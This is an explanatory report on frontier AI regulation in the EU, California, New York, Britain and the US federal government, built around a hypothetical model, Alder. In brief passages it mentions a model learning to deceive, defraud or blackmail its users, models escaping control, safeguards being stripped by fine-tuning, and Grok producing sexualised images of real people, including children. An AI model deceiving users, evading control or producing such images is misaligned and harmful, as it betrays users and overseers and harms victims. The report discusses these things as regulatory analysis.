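In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to follow up with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The signatories complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check those claims.

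Under draft rules described by Rijo (2026) in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, the Commission could have up to ten years to impose a fine, because any of six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year limit.

The companies named so far held the models on their own computers, so the Commission has yet to show publicly how it would use its powers against a model whose weights have been published. It could fine the developer and order it to stop distributing the weights, but a recall would not reach copies already downloaded.

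The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems but not the duties on model providers. The Council gave final approval to the AI part of the Digital Omnibus in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and that part is now law, unlike the part on data protection. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028.

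National authorities, which will enforce many of the system rules, were not ready. A European Parliament briefing cited by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) found that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission whom to contact about market surveillance.

The Commission can therefore enforce the duties on models for sixteen months before those on high-risk systems apply. Until December 2027, a company that fine-tunes Alder on a billion tokens and sells it to employers for sorting job applications has neither the Act's high-risk duties nor a model provider's duties.

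## California's move from regulating models to regulating developers

California's legislature passed a bill with a compute threshold for modified models a year before the European Commission published its one-third test. The bill attached most of its duties to very large models and copies of them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a law that places its main duties on large companies and mostly requires them to publish information and submit reports. New York has since adopted much of the same text.

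### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. Training Alder took only about an eighth of that many operations, so the bill would not have covered it, although the EU would presume it to have systemic risk. Suppose Alder's developer trains a successor, Alder 2, with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, at a computing cost of $120 million. The training takes 6 × (500 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Alder 2 exceeds both thresholds, so the bill would have covered it.

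Anyone who fine-tuned Alder 2 with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its legal developer. Reaching that compute threshold would mean training Alder 2 on another 10 trillion tokens. Unlike the EU's test, the threshold did not scale with the original model's training compute. It is 25% of the compute used to train Alder 2, but only 3% of the compute for a model trained with 10²⁷ operations. A state agency would have had to update the threshold every year from 2027.

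Below the threshold, the altered model was a "covered model derivative", as were unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The original developer's duties extended to these derivatives. A stranger who trained Alder 2 to stop refusing requests would have had none of a developer's duties, but Alder 2's developer would have had to plan for such a change before training the original model. The developer's safety protocol had to include tests of whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk and explain how the tests dealt with later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

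The bill was ambiguous about cheap modifications. Its clause on fine-tuned derivatives mentions a cost above $10 million, which could describe either the threshold or the fine-tuning. On the second reading, a model that a third party fine-tuned for a few hundred dollars would have been neither a covered model nor a derivative. The legislature probably didn't intend this, since removing safeguards is usually cheap.

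The bill also required the developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training, the model and its derivatives, but only for copies the developer controlled, so nobody had to recall published weights. The duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours also applied only to copies the developer controlled. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed the ability to cut off customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, but someone fine-tuning Alder 2 would normally use far less than that.

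The AI safety bill that Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent covered models and their derivatives from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would also have barred them from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk of this. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described developers' liability more narrowly, as limited to models they directly control.

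This gave developers who release weights reason to fear the bill. A company that hosts Alder 2 could cite its filters and monitoring as evidence of reasonable care, but it would largely lose that defence if it published the weights. If a violation led to deaths or damage, the attorney general could seek compensation and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute ($12 million for Alder 2), or up to 30% ($36 million) for a later violation. The bill also voided licence terms that passed the liability on to downloaders.

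Liability was not automatic, however. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, an exclusion that resembles the marginal-risk argument. Courts could also consider how a developer's precautions compared with those of similar companies.

### Regulating applications instead

Many opponents argued that lawmakers should regulate what people do with AI rather than the models themselves. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared AI technology to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also wanted to regulate applications. On this view, a model has no particular purpose until someone builds something with it, so the law should target the employer who uses it to reject applicants or the criminal who uses it for fraud. Researchers and developers could then share models freely.

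Newsom (2024) accepted part of this in his veto message. He objected that SB 1047 ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He also warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This second objection supports covering more models, or choosing them differently, rather than regulating applications. He agreed with the bill's author that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

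The main objection to regulating applications is that some harms have no responsible user who could prevent them. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model may learn during training to deceive people, and that its users generally cannot detect or correct this. If the model then defrauds or blackmails those users, a rule on use would make the victims responsible for preventing the harm. In a biological weapons attack, the user is the attacker, and no provider can intervene if the attacker has downloaded the weights.

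Rules on applications can also cost more than rules on models, because they apply to many more people. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments and risk plans wherever AI made decisions that could materially affect someone's access to services such as banking or opportunities such as employment. Since it defined "decision" broadly, an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, where an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

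That example shows bad drafting more than a flaw in the approach. Regulating applications makes sense for hiring, lending and medicine, where an identifiable organisation makes the decisions and can change how it makes them. It is much less useful against the rare, severe harms that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops the cost test. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer". Most of the duties apply to this group.

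A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The framework must also cover models the developer uses only internally. The developer largely decides what to include in the framework but must follow it, review it every year and publicly justify material changes within 30 days.

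All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model, including its intended uses and any restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarize their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

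The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. A start-up with wealthy investors but little revenue could therefore train a frontier model and have reporting duties without facing this penalty.

SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, annual audits, duty of care and ban on unreasonably risky releases. Under SB 53, a large developer could publish Alder 2's weights together with an alarming risk assessment, as long as its own framework allowed the release and the developer did not mislead the public about the danger.

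The law has no separate rules for open-weight models. "Deploying" a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify, so publishing the weights requires the same report as opening an API. The framework has to cover security only for unreleased weights, which avoids the oddity in the EU's duty to guard against theft.

If Alder 2's developer substantially modifies the model, it must publish a new report when it deploys the new version, and its framework must explain how it decides which modifications are substantial. On the most natural reading, SB 53 does not cover other people who fine-tune Alder 2, because a frontier developer must itself have used enough computing power to cross the threshold. The law also does not make clear whether Alder 2's developer must report an incident involving a copy that someone else has altered. The developer must report incidents "pertaining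 to" its own models, but the altered copy may no longer be one of them, and the developer may never hear about the incident.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she considered the original too vague about its obligations for large models. She signed the amendments, which aligned it with California's law, on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, from the New York State Senate (2026), copies most of SB 53's definitions, including the compute and revenue thresholds and the treatment of released weights. The main differences concern enforcement:

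| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Registration of large developers | None | Disclosure statement at least every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |

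The regulator, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, can also add reporting requirements, so the two laws may diverge again. Academic research at the state's accredited universities is exempt.

New York's lawmakers gave more thought to models that someone else has modified. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Hochul's approval memorandum, which would let a developer reporting an incident with such a model describe the limits of its knowledge. This assumes that developers will sometimes report on copies they do not control. The amended Act omits that wording but preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

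### The case for regulating the company

In July 2025, between the two California bills, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for regulating large AI developers as companies. Their sample statute would cover anyone spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They also call a mixed approach a sensible intermediate step. Under that approach, a model's size triggers duties that cover the whole company. SB 53 comes close to this but adds a revenue test.

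Their case against SB 1047's trigger starts with o1-mini, the smaller version of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It outperformed many leading models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Counting operations is also difficult, because lawmakers would have to decide, for instance, whether to include failed training runs or the computing used to generate artificial training text. A law triggered by dangerous abilities would avoid these questions but would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities.

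They add that some dangers come from the company rather than from any one model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the computers that monitor safety. A developer might also have a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. The two could be dangerous together, even if each would pass a test on its own.

Regulating the company also makes the definition of a new model less important. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers could regularly disclose any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies they had found in any of their models. SB 53 follows this idea for internal use, with large developers normally sending the state a summary of their risk assessments every three months. For models offered to others, the law still depends on what counts as new or substantially modified.

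### When a small firm modifies a large firm's model

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Regulators supervise banks continuously because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. A drug manufacturer, by contrast, usually can't do anything to make a drug riskier after it has left the factory. A hosted model resembles the bank's product, while published weights are more like the drug, except that customers can change the formula. Supervising a developer can improve its decision about whether to publish the weights, but has little effect on the copies after that.

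Suppose a five-person firm downloads Alder 2, fine-tunes it on a billion tokens to find software flaws, removes its refusals and sells it. The fine-tuning takes 3 × 10²¹ operations, 1/40,000 of the number used in the original training. The firm is far below both SB 53's compute threshold and Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold, so it has no duties under either approach.

SB 1047 would not have made the firm a developer either, but it would have required Alder 2's developer to take reasonable care that modified copies did not cause a critical harm. California dropped that duty in SB 53. The original developer may still consider modifications in its risk assessment, but SB 53 does not specifically require it to.

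Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach would cover too little if models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons. If only a few firms made such models, lawmakers could write another set of company rules for them. Otherwise, they admit they have no very good answer. Restricting possession of powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. They recommend spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models, and argue that the leading developers would still need their own rules.

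This problem may arise soon, since AISI found that the best open-weight models were only months behind closed ones in computer security. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it did not cover smaller models, but SB 53, which he signed, does not cover them either.

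### Attempts to override state law

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws since SB 53 passed. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act, where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

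Congress does have the power to override state laws, and SB 53 itself yields to federal law where the two conflict. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would restrict state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, objected that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

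In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still make rules for companies and individuals who use AI, so the bill would push them towards regulating applications. The word "new" suggests that SB 53 and the RAISE Act would survive, but New York might struggle to add reporting duties later.

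LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. On 19 November, Trahan proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January. As of 29 November, Congress had enacted none of these attempts to override state law.

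## Abusive imagery: Britain's ban on certain models and laws on images

California and New York put no duties on a third party who fine-tunes a published model, but Britain makes it a crime to fine-tune one to produce child sexual abuse images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model built or altered for that purpose. The offence concerns the model itself, so prosecutors need not prove that anyone has produced an image with it.

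The ban on these models departs from the government's usual approach. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the written answer to Parliament that announced the ban, technology minister Feryal Clark (2025) said that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use".

### Why a ban on images was not enough

British law already made it a crime to create, possess or distribute abuse images, including AI-generated ones. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026), offenders were altering off-the-shelf models to make them better at producing such images, sometimes in the likeness of a particular child, and selling the altered models at a large profit. The models themselves were legal, so police could do little about a seller who kept no images.

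Openly released image generators make this possible because no provider sees what a user produces with a private copy. Other people see the images only if the user shares them or the police seize the user's computer. The factsheet also cites a web page that linked to models altered to depict 128 named victims of abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and works to have them removed, discovered the page.

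IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Videos rose by 26,385% to 3,443, which implies that the IWF had found only 13 in 2024. The number of still images must therefore have fallen in 2025, but it rose sharply afterwards. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

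These figures are a poor measure of how much material exists, because they depend on where analysts look and leave out material kept on private machines. They also don't separate images made with altered models from those made with ordinary products whose filters failed. They support the claim that the problem is large, but they can't show how much of it a ban on models would prevent.

### What the offence covers

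A person commits the offence in either of two ways:

- by making or adapting a "thing" for use in creating abuse images, or in facilitating their creation;
- by possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing that someone has made or adapted for that use.

A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. The term therefore covers a full set of weights and a website built for the purpose. It should also cover an adapter file, which facilitates the creation of images even though it can't produce one without the original model.

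The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent or connivance, the director is guilty too. The law also applies to acts abroad by British nationals and companies. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has matching offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland, but the Scottish one covers only photographs and images that look like photographs. The others also cover certain drawings and cartoons.

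The defendant must prove any defence. Someone who received a model without asking for it has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Someone charged with possessing or supplying a model can also argue that they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect. That defence would protect a person who downloaded a file with a misleading description, but it is not available to the model's maker. Other defences cover preventing and investigating crime, the intelligence agencies, and online safety work for the media regulator Ofcom.

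Internet companies have separate protection. A network that merely carries the file commits no offence. A site that stores the file for a user is not liable if it did not know what the file was and promptly removes it or disables access on finding out. The offence therefore gives a model hub a strong reason to act on a report but does not require it to inspect every upload.

The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but most of it takes effect only when ministers set a date. Only some provisions began on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide for police forces by the law firm DWF. The offence on models was not among them, and the official text still showed no start date for it in August.

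### A purpose test

The British offence depends on the purpose of a modification, whereas the European Commission's threshold depends on whether the modification used a third of the model's original training compute. Someone who alters a model for the prohibited purpose commits the offence even if they use only a millionth of that compute.

Suppose three people download the same general image generator. The first uses it unchanged to make an abuse image. This is the old offence of creating an image, but the person does not possess a banned model. The second alters the generator to produce abuse images and sells it without ever running it, which is the new offence. The third alters it to draw medical diagrams and commits neither offence, although all three models can produce the same illegal output.

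The developer of the original generator is in the same position as the third person. The factsheet states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who optimise models specifically for abuse images. This narrow scope spares researchers and small firms the burden that a low compute threshold would impose. It also lets a developer publish a generator with weak safeguards, or one trained on unsuitable pictures, without committing this offence.

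The difficult cases are models with more than one use. Someone might remove every restriction from a generator and advertise it for adult pornography, knowing that some customers want it for abusive imagery. Nobody can read a model's purpose from its weights, so prosecutors would have to infer it from advertisements, messages, the training material or the model's name, and a careful seller would leave little of this evidence. In a Savanta poll published by the IWF, 82% of British adults wanted the government to ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design, which the offence does not do.

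UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* amendment papers contain a broader proposal by Baroness Kidron and three other peers. It would have required providers of general online services, including language models, to assess the risk of users creating abuse images with their service. A provider regulated under the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on internet platforms, would also have had to report any risk to Ofcom within two working days and agree on how to reduce it. The offence as enacted has no such duty.

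A purpose test works well here because nobody has a legitimate reason to possess a model made for abuse images, except for policing or safety testing. It would work much less well for computer security. The five-person firm that fine-tunes Alder 2 to find software flaws may be selling it to defenders, but a thief can use the same file.

### Letting companies test their models

A ban on images makes it legally risky to test whether a general model can produce them. In a House of Lords debate in November 2025, a speaker warned that testers could be prosecuted for creating illegal images during a test (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). A government memorandum published by UK Parliament adds that developers therefore can't tell when their safeguards fail or verify that a correction works.

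The government's solution is a defence for testers the Secretary of State has authorised. An early version of the bill covered only tests connected with abuse-image generators. *L Hanson to L Davies of Gower*, a minister's letter to a fellow peer, describes a wider power that also covers extreme pornography, intimate images shared without consent and advice on grooming. Ministers must create the defence through regulations, which can set conditions on who may test and how.

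This could help most before a developer publishes weights, when it can still retrain or withhold the model. But the defence permits testing without requiring it, so a developer can choose not to find out what its model can do.

### Nudification tools

A second offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* comes closer to regulating general products. Since 29 June, it has been a crime to make, adapt or supply a tool that produces fake intimate images of people. The maximum sentence is three years, and ordinary possession is not an offence.

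The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant was making or supplying the tool for that use. A company can't avoid liability simply by calling its product a photo editor. It has a defence if it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make such images without consent.

As with SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, a company that hosts its model could meet this standard more easily than one that publishes the weights. I don't think it is clear how much a court would expect of an open-weight developer. Filtering the training data and testing the model may be enough if the court considers only the steps available to that developer, but publishing a capable image editor could become risky if the court compares the developer with a hosted service. The Home Office's October guidance for police, *Making or supplying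 purported intimate image generators* (2026), is non-statutory, so the courts will have to settle the question.

### Grok in January 2026

The limits of a ban on purpose-built models were clear before Parliament passed it. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is also available on the social network X. From late December 2025, X users asked it to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

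Grok was a general product, so the offence on models would probably not have covered it even if it had been in force. Governments relied on rules for platforms instead. In a Lords debate on 7 January, a minister said that companies could face significant fines for failing to take down illegal content (Westminster Brief, *Computer-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. Two days later, X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January under the EU's law on large platforms.

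X therefore changed the product before either regulator reached a finding. Like OpenAI with GPT-4o, the company could do so because it ran the model itself.

The episode also exposed a gap in the rules on hosted services. In early February Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app, because of how the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots. It could, however, investigate the same model's use on a social network. According to Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* (2026), the Crime and Policing Act includes measures on chatbots and a power for ministers to make further regulations.

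Ministers also acted against users. On 15 January, a minister signed the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, which brought into force on 6 February the offences of creating a fake intimate image of an adult and requesting one. The offences apply to people whether they use a private copy of a model or Grok, but they don't cover the January images, which were made before the offences took effect.

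### Removal within 48 hours

The main American federal law on these images is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic computer-made ones. The maximum sentence for publication is two years in prison if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a child.

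Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have also needed a procedure for removal requests. Once the person shown makes a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, which did not yet apply during the Grok episode and would not have required X to stop Grok from making more images. Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also imposes a 48-hour duty for intimate images.

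A removal duty helps victims whichever model produced the image, and they don't have to identify who made it. But they have to find the image first, and other people can save it and post it elsewhere before the 48-hour deadline. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the deadline would push platforms to remove lawful material without checking the complaint.

| Rule | Hosted service | Private user | Site distributing a model file |
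|---|---|---|---|
| British offence on abuse-image models | Only if made or adapted for that use | Yes, for possession alone | If it knows and does not promptly remove the file |
| British offence on nudification tools | Yes, unless it took all reasonable steps | Only for making, adapting or supplying a tool | If it knows and does not promptly remove the file |
| British laws on images | Platforms must find and remove abuse images | Yes, including for creating an image | Not for the model file |
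| Take It Down Act | Only as a platform for users' posts | For publishing an image or threatening to | Not for the model file |

American law is weaker than British law against someone who keeps the images at home. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children, because the Constitution protects the private possession of obscene material. The judge let charges of producing and distributing the images proceed. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) contrasts American and British law. In Britain, possessing the images is already a crime, and possessing a model made to produce them will be one too.

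### Enforcement

Prosecutors cannot use the offence covering models until it is in force, so British cases have relied on older laws. TRT Haber's *İngiltere'de yapay zekayla çocuk istismarına verilen 2 yıllık cezaya Londra Polisi tepki* reports that a court sentenced a man to two years and four months for making sexual AI images from pictures of children and women. London's Metropolitan Police called the sentence disappointing.

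The new offence would help most where police find an altered model but few images, or where they can trace a seller. It gives them no new way to discover a model on a private computer, so they will still depend on tips, payments, undercover work and searches made for other reasons. In November 2026, DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) announced that platforms must remove users as soon as those users share abuse material, a rule that also takes effect only after someone has shared an image.

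## The 2025 American export rule for model weights

In January 2025, the United States added the weights of general AI models to its list of controlled exports, based mainly on how much computation was used to train them. The rule is meant to keep the most advanced weights from those who might misuse them, but it exempts any model whose weights are public. In May 2025, the government announced that it would not enforce the rule, though by mid-2026 it had not formally repealed it.

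### How export controls work

*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes how American export controls work. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the president to regulate exports, mostly through the Department of Commerce. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. An exporter has to check whether an item is on the list, whether the destination requires a licence and whether an exception applies. Officials often review licence applications with a presumption of approval or of denial.

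The controls continue to apply after an item leaves the United States. They cover "re-export", which means sending the item from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfer", which means a change of user or use within a foreign country. If an American company sends a controlled file to a customer in Paris, the customer may need American permission to pass it on to a firm in São Paulo. Some controls also cover items made entirely abroad with American technology.

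The export control system does not cover "published" technology, which roughly means technology that anyone can obtain and is free to share. A company may need a licence to send a secret chip design to a foreign customer, but not to send a textbook on chip design.

### What the rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Alder 2 was trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the rule applies to it as long as its developer keeps the weights private.

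The count includes fine-tuning. If more than a tenth of a model's training uses unpublished data from a single other model, the developer must also count the operations that generated the data. If that other model is closed, its own training counts too. A small model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, mostly on answers from a closed version of Alder 2, would therefore count as at least 1.4 × 10²⁶ and come under the rule. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the other model's training doesn't count in such cases.

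The bureau chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. A rival may know or reconstruct the architecture, but training new weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. The same rule therefore restricts exports of those chips. The bureau also noted that safeguards are easier to remove with access to the weights, and that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model. It did not control models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations because they were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers.

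Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on where the recipient is and where its parent company has its headquarters. The rule lists 18 favoured destinations besides the United States, including Britain, France, Japan and Taiwan, but not EU members such as Poland and Austria. For a closed Alder 2, it works like this:

| Who would hold the weights | Licence |
|---|---|
| A French company, at a site in France or Brazil | Not needed if the site meets the security conditions |
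| A Brazilian company, even at a site in France | Needed, with a presumption of denial |
| A Chinese company | Needed, with a presumption of denial |

Under the rule, Brazilian companies can buy limited numbers of advanced chips, but they face the same restrictions on model weights as Chinese companies. They can still use Alder 2 through an app or API, since the rule places no new restrictions on either. In June 2026 the US government went further and treated access to two Claude models as an export.

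### Storing weights abroad

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the regulatory text that sets the security conditions for the French company's sites. The operator must follow a demanding federal cybersecurity standard and have an accredited outside assessor confirm this every year. Server rooms must not have windows. The site needs either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The operator must also vet staff, watch for insider threats and keep the weights on devices that no other organisation uses.

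It must also limit how fast data can leave through any interface that gives direct or indirect access to the weights. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the whole model within six months, the interface may offer only narrow, well-defined functions, such as answering questions. Alder 2 has 500 billion weights, which take up about 10¹² bytes at two bytes each. The stricter condition would therefore apply from a rate of about

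10¹² bytes ÷ (182.5 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

A chatbot that sends each user 200 bytes of text a second reaches that rate with about 320 simultaneous users.

### Weights made abroad with American chips

If a Brazilian laboratory trains a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on chips that American export rules already cover, those rules also cover the model's weights, wherever the laboratory sends them. They cover later versions too, even if the laboratory fine-tunes them on other chips. The bureau thought nobody could train such a large model without advanced chips, and it had found that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology.

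Under the rule, American cloud companies should also treat it as a warning sign if a customer whose parent company is outside the favoured destinations wants to train a model above the threshold. The cloud company should ask whether the customer intends to export the weights. If it ignores the warning sign, it could be guilty of aiding an illegal export.

### Why published weights are exempt

Alder 2's developer would need a licence to send the weights to one company in São Paulo, but not to publish them for everyone, including the Chinese army. The security conditions end by stating that they do not "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". The developer could therefore store the weights under guard to meet those conditions and still upload them to a public hub.

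The Bureau of Industry and Security deliberately exempted published model weights from the rule. It generally exempted published material, and it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also judged the best open-weight models to be less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because closed developers had better methods that they kept secret.

The bureau also concluded that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups use open-weight models to study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small companies use them to build products that need expertise the large developers lack. The bureau's example was translation software. Governments and independent researchers can also examine the risks of an open-weight model themselves. The bureau promised to keep monitoring those risks and to consider what to do if they grew.

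### How one open release frees closed models

The rule also exempts some closed models. In its explanation of the rule, the bureau describes these as less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model, and argues that nobody would have a reason to divert one when a better model was freely available.

The binding text uses a less direct test. Its threshold is the number of operations it would take, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the most advanced published model, as measured by a combination of widely used benchmarks. Closed models trained with fewer operations are exempt. As the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains, the threshold therefore changes with the best published model.

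Suppose a rival developer trains a model, Birch, that is as capable as Alder 2, using the most efficient published methods and 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Alder 2 took only 1.2 × 10²⁶ because its developer has better, secret methods. The rule covers both models as long as both are closed.

Then Birch's developer publishes its weights. The rule no longer covers Birch, and the threshold for closed models rises from 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Alder 2 is now below the threshold, so Alder 2's developer can send the closed weights to São Paulo without a licence under 4E091, though other export rules, such as those on weapons programmes, still apply.

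Birch's release changes the position of every closed model near the threshold. The table adds two imaginary ones, Cedar and Rowan.

| Closed model | Training operations | Ability compared with Birch | Covered after Birch's release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 2 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Equal | No |
| Cedar | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | Higher | No |
| Rowan | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | Lower | Yes |

Exempting Alder 2 from the licence requirement is reasonable, because a buyer who wanted a model that good could download Birch. This applies the marginal-risk argument as a legal test. By the same argument, Cedar should stay controlled and Rowan should be exempt, but the binding text has the opposite result because its threshold is a number of operations. Alder 2 might not be exempt either. If the best published methods could match Birch with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would rise only to that figure, and Alder 2 would still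 need a licence despite being no more capable than a model anyone can download.

Exporters can work out a model's status from the bureau's guidance or from technical opinions by the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. They can also ask the bureau to decide. The threshold does not fall when someone discovers a more efficient way to train, so that exporters have some certainty.

The exemption applies no matter who published the leading open-weight model, so a Chinese developer could lift American controls from American closed models by publishing the weights of a better one. If open-weight models trail closed ones in general ability by four to eight months, as Britain's AISI has estimated, the rule might cover a typical closed model for only about that long.

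### Further training of a published model

A model derived from published weights is also exempt, even if the modified version is closed, as long as the additional training stays within a limit. The limit is 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the figure calculated for the best published model, whichever is higher. (The bureau's explanation gives the first number as 2 × 10²⁵, but the binding text has 2.5 × 10²⁵.) After Birch's release, the 25% figure is 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so that becomes the limit.

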